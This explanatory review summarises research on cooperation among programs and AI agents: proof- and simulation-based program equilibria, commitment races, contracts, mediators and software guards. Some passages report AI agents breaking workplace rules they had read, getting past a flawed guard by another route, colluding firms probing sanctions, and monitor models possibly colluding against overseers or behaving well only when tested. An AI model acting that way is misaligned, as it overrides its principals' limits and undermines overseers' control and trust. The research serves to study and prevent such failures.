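Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, provided that the limit on the length of proofs is high enough. This outcome is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

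A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why both programs cooperate. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so Löb's theorem applies.

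The argument avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can then prove S, and can also prove that S has a proof. Putting the two together gives them a proof that both will cooperate.
2. Programs that find such a proof cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
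3. That is exactly what S asserts, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof and, by step 2, both programs cooperate.

The full version also keeps track of the length of each proof, to make sure that the programs find it before they give up.

The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier, because the prediction that both will defect is also self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that have cooperated only because neither could predict the other's defection may stop cooperating if they open their records to each other.

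DupocBot can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it, but only if they are easy enough to analyse. It defects against a program that is too tangled, even if that program would have cooperated. Searching through every possible proof is also hopelessly slow, since an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^2,000 texts of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the search could start with likely proofs, such as the known one for two DupocBots. That would make it fast, but the more the programmers rely on such shortcuts, the more they have to agree on beforehand.

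### Running the other program

A program can also predict another by running it. If two programs ran each other and copied the result, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its move. When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a simulated program cooperates outright, after 20 programs on average. Every program in the chain copies that move, so the two players always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation from this one only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.2.

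Simulation needs no proofs, so it also works on programs that are too complex to analyse. Designers don't have to agree on one method either. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and proof-based programs cooperate with each other.

With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines where the simulations stop. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that comparing texts can. To get all those outcomes through simulation, players therefore need a source of randomness that none of them controls.

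### Stable outcomes can be bad

Kalai and colleagues proved a general result about commitments of this kind, which can be programs, contracts or instructions to an agent. In any two-player game with a finite number of moves, suitable commitments can make an outcome stable as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player who defects never gets less. The commitments are voluntary, and the players need to meet only once. They call the result a folk theorem because it matches a well-known theorem for repeated games.

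In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better, so both spouses can settle peacefully.

But the theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the players' devices make Row cooperate every time and let Column defect 60% of the time. Row averages 1.2 and Column 4.2. If Row submits any other device, Column's device always defects and Row gets at most 1, so Row has no reason to switch. Mutual defection also remains stable, because no program does better against one that always defects than by defecting too. Commitment devices thus make cooperation possible without making it likely or fair. Kalai and colleagues suggest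 that players could talk beforehand to agree on an outcome, as buyers and sellers do before they sign a contract.

An outcome that suits the players can hurt everyone else. When two shops promise to match each other's prices, a price cut by one automatically lowers the other's price. Neither can win customers by charging less, so both can charge what a monopolist would.

Secrets can also prevent cooperation, especially between states. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that demands territory from a neighbour whose army may be weak or strong. If the country thinks its neighbour is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong neighbour goes to war. The neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. They prove that a peaceful settlement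 can be stable if each side's device reveals its secrets only to a device that has committed to the agreed terms. This is an attractive model for arms control, though it assumes that neither side can lie in its disclosures or escape its own commitment once it knows the other's secrets.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the ability to make commitments can start a race to commit first. Suppose two players must divide 10 between them, and both get nothing if they fight. If Row binds itself to take 8 or fight, Column does best to accept 2. Column could have done the same to Row, so each wants to commit first, perhaps before thinking it through. If both commit to taking 8, they fight and get nothing.

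Letting the players read each other's programs can make this worse. A program that reads its opponent and gives the best reply gets only 2 against a program that reads nothing and demands 8, so both players have a reason to submit the second kind. A player can protect itself with a program that fights rather than accept less than 5, but that program will also fight an opponent who sincerely believes that 6 is fair.

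The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. On 16 April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left only the narrower hope that conflict need not escalate to disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly. A waiting period before commitments become binding might also prevent some conflicting commitments, but somebody would have to impose it.

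Commitments also make threats more credible. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä thinks that complex AI systems may still find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. A trading partner has a reason to check a promise, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to examine it. Refusing doesn't help when the commitment device is so simple that nobody needs to study it. The smart contract that let an outsider extort 3 from Row comes close, since anyone could read its few terms.

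### Language models write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025) reports results for programs written by language models.

They first tested whether models could understand such code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. This task is easier than DupocBot's, which is to predict how another program will treat DupocBot itself.

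In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. After each match, the agents saw the result and each other's code, and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

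The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into variants of Tit for Tat. This was sensible because each match lasted ten rounds, and reciprocity works in repeated games without reading any code. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models would discover something like CliqueBot in a game played once.

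Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In the other game, two players collected coloured coins on a grid, and each player lost 2 points when the rival took a coin of their colour. The plain payoff-maximisers always took over in that game. Being able to read code did not reliably favour cooperation, at least for this one model.

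### How much the programs know

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked the theory by computer and extended it to programs that know only part of each other's code. AI models wrote most of the work's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The researchers confirmed that two DupocBots cooperate and corrected one of Critch and colleagues' examples.

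Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot turns it into CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects, and CupodBot, the more trusting program, cooperates and gets 0.

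Real players seldom see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial knowledge is useless if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. If each player submits a single program, the only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program from the outside has this weakness, because a program that can recognize a test can cooperate in every test and defect in the real interaction.

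To measure the effect of partial knowledge, the researchers simulated eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if the total probability of those it was willing to cooperate with was high enough. More successful programs spread over the course of the simulation. The researchers defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that the probabilities removed.

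Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% confidence, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at 47% transparency and in full cooperation at 48%. The threshold was 14% for programs that required 50% confidence and 100% for those that required certainty. These thresholds depend on which eight programs the researchers chose and on what they assumed about two pairings whose outcomes they could not prove. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but not through a single threshold, so the finding that transparency favors cooperation is more reliable than the exact figures.

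Duclaux and colleagues regard this result as a warning. AI developers use some models to monitor others, or have two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. If each model would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both prefer that neither reports, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against their overseers. Transparency between the models would help them evade control, even though it would help rival states trust each other. Developers may therefore want to inspect both models closely while limiting what each can learn about the other. This could be difficult when the two are copies of the same model, since each can then predict the other's behavior fairly well.

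### From short programs to neural networks

CliqueBot and DupocBot are a few lines long, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. In that case, DupocBot would find no proof that the network will cooperate, so it would defect. Leskelä points out that researchers still cannot explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, despite years of work and a complete map of their connections.

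Simulation avoids the need for proof, but each player would need a working copy of the other's network. Companies and governments guard their networks closely, and a rival could use the copy for its own purposes. The network might also behave differently if it detected that it was being simulated.

It is more practical for a network to write a short program to make its moves, as Kimi K2 did. The other side then has to understand only the program. But the program binds the network only in moves that go through it, so the network can still act elsewhere. Leskelä warns that even a system that redesigned itself to be fully readable might have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

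Each player must run the program it shows. If Column shows Row a copy of CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects, Row cooperates and Column gets 5. Tennenholtz's game rules this out because a single computer receives and runs both programs. In practice, the players would need an operator they both trust, a smart contract, or hardware that can prove which program it is running. They would also need to prevent either player from switching programs after reading the other's, perhaps by first exchanging hashes of their programs, as in the sealed auction.

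Even a computer that runs the programs correctly only works out the moves. Tennenholtz notes that it need not have any authority to carry them out, so if a program chooses "do not build the missile", somebody still has to comply.

### Other ways for AI systems to commit

Leskelä considers a wider range of ways advanced AI systems could make credible commitments to one another and finds a serious weakness in each.

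| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems read each other's code or reasoning | Systems built with current methods are opaque |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system checks everyone's intentions | High cost, and it may still misread them |
| Network of trust | Systems that understand each other vouch for others | Depends on which systems happen to be similar or share a history |
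| Automatic device | A simple mechanism reacts to events by itself | Too crude for complex agreements |
| Delegation | A system sends an agent whose own goals favour keeping the deal | The agent may be just as opaque |
| Repetition | Systems keep promises to protect their reputation | Fails when the stakes rise |

Repetition has the same weakness here as reciprocity in an arms race. A good record does little to offset this weakness, because a system that plans far ahead would keep its promises while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do later.

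A network of trust could work where two systems cannot read each other but both understand a third. If A and B share many components, and B and C have a long history together, B can vouch for A and C to each other. This makes B valuable to both, but also a target for bribery.

Leskelä hopes that AI systems might become more transparent over time. Early systems may be poor at making commitments, but their successors could redesign themselves to be easier to read if this brought them enough profitable agreements. Until then, systems with a lot to gain from cooperating might contribute resources to a central arbitrator. If they built it together, no single system could easily bias it. Leskelä expects an arbitrator that only verifies commitments to be more acceptable than one that also punishes. But it would have to remain far more capable than every system it checks, and keep collecting resources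 from them to do so. That capability, combined with access to every system's intentions, would make the arbitrator very powerful even without the authority to punish.

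## Contracts and mediators for language-model agents

Language models that can't read each other's code can still sign a contract in plain English, or let a mediator choose their moves by a published rule. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two older remedies, repetition and reputation.

### Four mechanisms in one game

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

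Under repetition, the same two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and each sees the last three rounds. Suppose a player responds to cheating by defecting for three rounds. The cheater gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in each of those three rounds that is played. The expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95, which is more than the cheater gained.

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round. A victim may never meet the cheater again, but later partners can see the cheater's record and defect in response. But a player who punishes a cheater also acquires a record of defection. The experiments therefore included two versions, one that showed only a partner's own recent games and a fuller one that also traced the records of the partner's earlier opponents, so that players could tell punishment from cheating.

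A mediator chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. A good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Row delegates, Column gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If Row doesn't delegate, Column gets the same payoff either way, because the mediator would defect for Column. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

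A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both players sign one that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

None of these mechanisms removes the option to defect. The contract deters defection with a fine, which the software collects every time and pays to the victim. Like any fixed fine, it fails once the gain from defecting is large enough. The mediator's rule doesn't have this weakness, because a player who doesn't delegate faces a defector however high the stakes are. But the rule binds only players who choose to delegate.

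Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the game, each mechanism can make that outcome stable, though repetition and reputation also require that further rounds be likely enough. The proofs follow a common plan. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. For contracts, the payment must exceed the most that anyone could gain by deviating. The proof for reputation requires the fuller records, so that players can tell who deserved punishment.

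As in the commitment folk theorem, universal defection also remains stable, so the proof leaves open whether real models will find the better outcome.

### How the models played

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, and the prompts used neutral names for the actions. The models also played three other games.

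- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone shares it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper one earns its price plus 2 and the other earns that same price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can share the returns or keep them.

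For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and a vote decided which one the players would use. The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after selection |
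|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Repetition worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored 0.77, but it scored only 0.33 in the public goods game, where each player had to deal with two others. Contracts scored 0.88 in the public goods game. They beat mediation overall mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

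Reputation did worst, and the fuller records that the theorem requires lowered the score further. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives outright. Each model has to work out what a record implies, and these models had no agreed norm for interpreting one.

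Contracts can also move points from one player to another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had cooperated. These averages varied widely between runs, but they show that one member can do badly even when the group's score is high.

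The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what would happen if users kept switching to more successful models. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share of the population grew or shrank according to its payoff against the others. Without a mechanism, what little cooperation existed disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that were worse at cooperating lost share, and the score rose almost to 1. This is encouraging because competition usually drives cooperation out. But the simulation included only six existing models, none of them built to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues leave testing such models to future work.

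Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these particular designs. A reputation system with a shared norm might do better, and contracts might do worse without the vote. Three runs are also too few to say much about any single pairing of models. Agents could use the same mechanisms to collude against outsiders. The contracts operated under ideal conditions, since the software detected every action and collected every payment.

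### What a contract cannot distinguish

Contracts outside the laboratory have to work with less information. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interested agents will therefore fall short of the best outcome under any realistic contract. They draw on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover every eventuality.

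They describe the language of a contract by the situations, or states, that it can tell apart. The language sorts states into groups, and a contract must apply the same rule to every state in a group. Sharing a rule does no harm if the same actions are best in every state of the group, but if the best actions differ, the group is "incontractible".

Suppose company A's agent can run a large job on servers that it shares with company B. On a quiet day, the job earns A 3 and costs B 1 in delays. On a busy day, it earns A 4 and costs B 10. Half of all days are busy. A should therefore run the job only on quiet days, for an average combined gain of 1 a day. Both agents can see how busy the servers are, but the contract can refer only to whether A ran the job. The contract can require A to pay B for running the job, but the payment must be the same on quiet and busy days.

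| Payment from A to B | When A runs the job | Average total gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Every day | −2 |
| Between 3 and 4 | Busy days only | −3 |
| More than 4 | Never | 0 |

No payment produces the right behaviour, because A most wants to run the job on the days when the job does the most harm. The best contract of this kind stops the job altogether and yields 1 a day less than the ideal.

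In the general proof, a contract fails in a state if none of the best combinations of actions is a Nash equilibrium there. Self-interested agents then get less than the best total in that state, and they cannot get more than the best total in any other. So if every available contract fails in some state that can occur, every contract falls short of the best total on average. The average loss is at least the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest reduction in the total from a wrong choice. In the example, this bound is one half times 2, or 1, which is exactly what the best contract loses.

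The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every available contract fails somewhere. Huang and colleagues show that this assumption holds in social dilemmas if a party can cheat without changing the evidence, or if the temptation to cheat exceeds the largest penalty the contract can impose. They accept that it does not hold when the contract can describe every relevant state, or when it can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

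It can also fail when the parties know something that the contract doesn't take into account. Suppose the contract lets B pay A 5 to cancel the job. On a busy day, cancelling saves B 10, so B pays, and A prefers the 5 to the 4 it would have earned. On a quiet day, cancelling would save B only 1, so B doesn't pay and A runs the job. The companies now get the best result every day, even though the contract never mentions how busy the servers are.

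In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued more generally that a contract can often do without a description of the state if the parties can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists have disputed these conditions, because real parties have limited foresight and real situations are complex. This method also needs someone like B who knows the cost and has a reason to pay. If the job slowed a thousand small customers a little, each might wait for another to pay to prevent it.

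### Agents that count other people's losses

Huang and colleagues propose building prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff, where λ is the weight they give to the group. Running the job on a busy day is then worth 4 − 6λ to A, so A doesn't run it if λ is above two-thirds. Running it on a quiet day is worth 3 + 2λ, so A runs it. With λ above two-thirds, A therefore makes the right choice every day without a contract.

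Because of this restraint, A earns an average of 1.5 a day, whereas a selfish agent with no contract would earn 3.5. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint leaves both agents better off only if both are prosocial, because each then benefits from the other's restraint.

To test the theory, the researchers had five language models play 27,000 one-off games based on the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, the stag hunt. In one scenario, two AI companies each decide whether to enforce safeguards against misuse. In the harder version, each company also chooses between high and low effort, which the contract cannot mention. The models negotiated in English. For enforced contracts, another model turned the agreement into code, which could fine players, transfer payments or override a forbidden choice.

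The table gives the share of games in the harder prisoner's dilemma that reached the highest possible total payoff, averaged over the five models.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | No instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced contract** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Enforced contracts got the selfish agents to cooperate in about 82% of games, but many of them then defected by making little effort, which the contract couldn't prevent. In the simpler version, without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could have been chance. These results fit the theory well.

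The prompt listed every payoff and told the prosocial agents to maximise the total, so their near-perfect results mainly show that they can follow this instruction. More surprisingly, when models were given no such instruction, an unenforced contract worked as well as an enforced one. However, the prompt did tell the models to honour their commitment, and the unenforced contract had little effect on models told to maximise their own payoff.

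In a second experiment, five agents fished for up to 12 months in a lake that held 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the stock would recover fully every time and the group would catch 600 tons in a year. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fishery last about four months longer.

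Enforced contracts did not raise the catch, even though a limit of 10 tons each would have been easy to write. The agents set limits that were far too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient. This failure doesn't support the theorem, because the language could express the ideal contract. The models didn't draft it, but better negotiators might. In a variant where the fish grew back at an unpredictable rate, which no contract could specify in advance, prosocial agents still caught about 109 tons more than selfish ones.

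### When others are selfish

Prosocial agents are easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make the fishery collapse and gain relative to the others as it does. They also estimated λ from how each model played without instructions. It was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other four models.

The results of *CoopEval* suggest that such a model does badly among selfish ones. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.132, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected. Selection then removed it from the population. Generosity may not fully explain why GPT-4o cooperated, since it sometimes chose its moves at random to "stay unpredictable", but the other models benefited from its cooperation either way.

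Huang and colleagues therefore want agents to verify each other's prosociality before they make a deal, perhaps by reading each other's code. For neural networks, this has the same difficulty as DupocBot. The line in the prompt that made these agents prosocial would be easy to read, but an owner could show one prompt and run the agent on another.

Tewolde objects that designers of an open system cannot assume that every agent receives the same moral instruction, or that an agent told to sacrifice its own payoff will still do so under stronger pressure to perform well. This objection is persuasive when the agents belong to rivals. A company that runs every agent in a system can tell them all to maximise the total payoff, and should do so where its contracts leave gaps. Competing companies and states cannot be sure that each other's agents will do the same, so they may have to accept the losses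 from incomplete contracts.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Someone with power over all the owners could influence which agents they deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediation at this earlier stage. Tennenholtz also introduced program equilibrium, in which players likewise choose programs to act for them.

In their main example, two companies deploy agents to bargain over a contract. Each company chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Without intervention, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23, but each could gain by switching to a cheap model.

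A platform could ban the tool. Both companies would still choose cheap models, but they would earn 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second company would lose slightly, so it would oppose the ban unless it were compensated. A payment of 0.10 from the first company would leave both better off than without the ban.

A mediator can also influence the choice by promising a payment that it never has to make. Suppose two companies must choose whether their agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, the first earns 5 and the second 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first company 6 if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language is now the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses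 it too, and the mediator pays nothing.

The outsider in *Game Manipulators* used a promise of this kind to extort money from Row. Even a well-meaning mediator has to decide which company benefits, because a promise to the second company would have produced the structured format and reversed the payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest the mediator could recommend one of the two formats at random, with equal probability. Each company would do best to follow the recommendation as long as the other did, and each would earn 4 on average.

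They take seriously the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a mediator could stifle useful innovation. They respond that researchers should work out which conditions justify intervention, such as large differences in information or power. They also propose counting outside suppliers as players when a ban would hurt them, as it would hurt the maker of the price tool.

A platform could in principle use the same powers to favour prosocial agents, for example by charging them lower fees, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them. It could do this only while it controlled something the owners needed, such as access to a marketplace or a model. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could collect such a fee.

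## Rules enforced by software on AI agents

A company that runs AI agents can impose rules on them without their agreement, which a contract or a mediator would require. It can state a rule in the agents' instructions, penalise them for breaking it, or block forbidden actions with software placed between the agents and their tools. Experiments published in 2026 tested all three approaches.

### Telling agents the rule

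*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models in simulated workplaces where the only way to finish a job was to break a rule. For example, an agent might have to send a batch of payments, one of which lacked a required approval that nobody was available to give. The right response was to do the rest of the work and report back.

The agents broke a rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in a company document. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to keep going until the job was done and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

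The agents had usually read the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it used any work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%. A company can therefore prevent many violations by choosing its model carefully, but this doesn't help a marketplace that admits other people's agents.

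Agents can also ignore simple numerical limits. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar coding systems, one that enforced its limits in software and one that only stated them in the prompt. Agents in the second system often exceeded their limits, once reaching 67 iterations when the limit was 30.

### Blocking a forbidden transfer

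*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS research programme, compared written rules with blocking in the same task. It covers 5,280 episodes, 2,304 of them in the main experiment.

In the main experiment, an agent working for an organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use Alpha's specialist or send the file to one at another organisation, Beta. The file's original permission forbids sending it to Beta without approval, unless the agent first removes the sensitive material in an authorised way. In every scenario, using Beta's specialist is worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent gets approval first. Using Alpha's specialist is worth between 2 and 10 points, depending on the scenario. Four models each played 96 scenarios under each of six treatments, giving 384 episodes per treatment.

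| Treatment | Episodes with a violation | Episodes finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks an alterable record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

Nobody had told the agents in the first row about the restriction, so their 46 violations were not disobedience but a measure of how much the task tempted them to take the restricted action. The detailed rule stated that processing a file does not lift its restrictions and listed what the agent could do instead.

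All 22 violations under the weaker guard occurred in scenarios where ordinary processing of the file could change the record the guard checked, while the original permission stayed the same. The guard worked as designed but checked the wrong record. Abdullah X built in this flaw deliberately, to see whether models would use it without being told to look for loopholes. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none. In 8 of the 32 episodes where this guard blocked an attempt, the agent broke the rule later.

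The two treatments with no violations worked in different ways. Under the detailed rule, the agents never tried to send the file improperly. Under the stronger guard, they tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. They then finished the job safely in 44 of those episodes and did not finish it in the other seven.

The written rule prevented attempts to break it, while the guard stopped attempts from succeeding. A written rule depends on the model to follow it, but it can cover actions that no software checks. A guard works whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as it checks the right record and the agent cannot bypass it. Agents behind the guard still tried to break the rule in more than one episode in eight, which the final count of violations does not show. If the guard failed, those attempts would become violations. Using a detailed rule and a guard together seems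 sensible, though Abdullah X did not test that combination.

The 44 recoveries matter because a guard that ended every risky job would be safe but not very useful. *AgentLTL* (2026) also suggests that agents usually accept a block. For the type of rule they resisted most, agents warned about a forbidden action repeated it on the next turn in about 4% of cases. But that figure counts only exact repeats, and the agents that got past the weaker guard in POLIS did so by another route.

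The main experiment used mostly small models in a scripted workflow of at most six actions. Handing the file to a specialist usually ended the episode, so no second agent had to make a decision. A smaller test of the hardest scenarios added three larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They broke the restriction in 40.3% of episodes with no rule and 13.9% with the weaker guard, but never with the detailed rule or the stronger guard. A count of 0 in 384 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which would be too high for an agent that handles thousands of confidential files.

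### Fining firms that collude

A guard cannot prevent some forbidden behaviour by blocking a single action. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied one such case, collusion between two simulated firms run by language models. In each round, the firms decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose.

An example shows why they might collude. Suppose each product sells for $100 minus the number of units on the market. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If they compete in both products, each earns about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each earns $900. Either could then make an extra $100 in a round by entering the rival's market, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating harms their customers.

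The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions, with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition the firms had no rule against collusion, and in another their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, software monitored the market and applied a published list of escalating sanctions: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again, and each received a notice of its status every round.

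The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both with the levels expected under competition and combined the results into a score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
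| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The sanctions worked by deterrence, since the software never changed what a firm chose to produce except during a suspension. It took action in 81 of the 90 games, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, which shows that the firms kept testing the rule.

A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), sets out the theory. A rule in a prompt lacks an "or else", a penalty for breaking it, so an agent under enough pressure may override it. Sanctions add that penalty and, as explained earlier, deter when the expected fine, *pF*, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the example, colluding brings an extra $178 a round, and a fine of 35% on $900 is $315, so the fine deters collusion if the software imposes it in more than about 56% of the rounds in which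 the firms collude.

Two features of the experiment make its result harder to interpret. The software detected collusion partly from specialisation and market dominance, which the researchers also used to score the outcome. Firms that learned to keep both measures low would appear to have stopped colluding even if they had found another way to keep prices up. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. The notices also advised firms to diversify across products, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines.

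### Why the written rules fared differently

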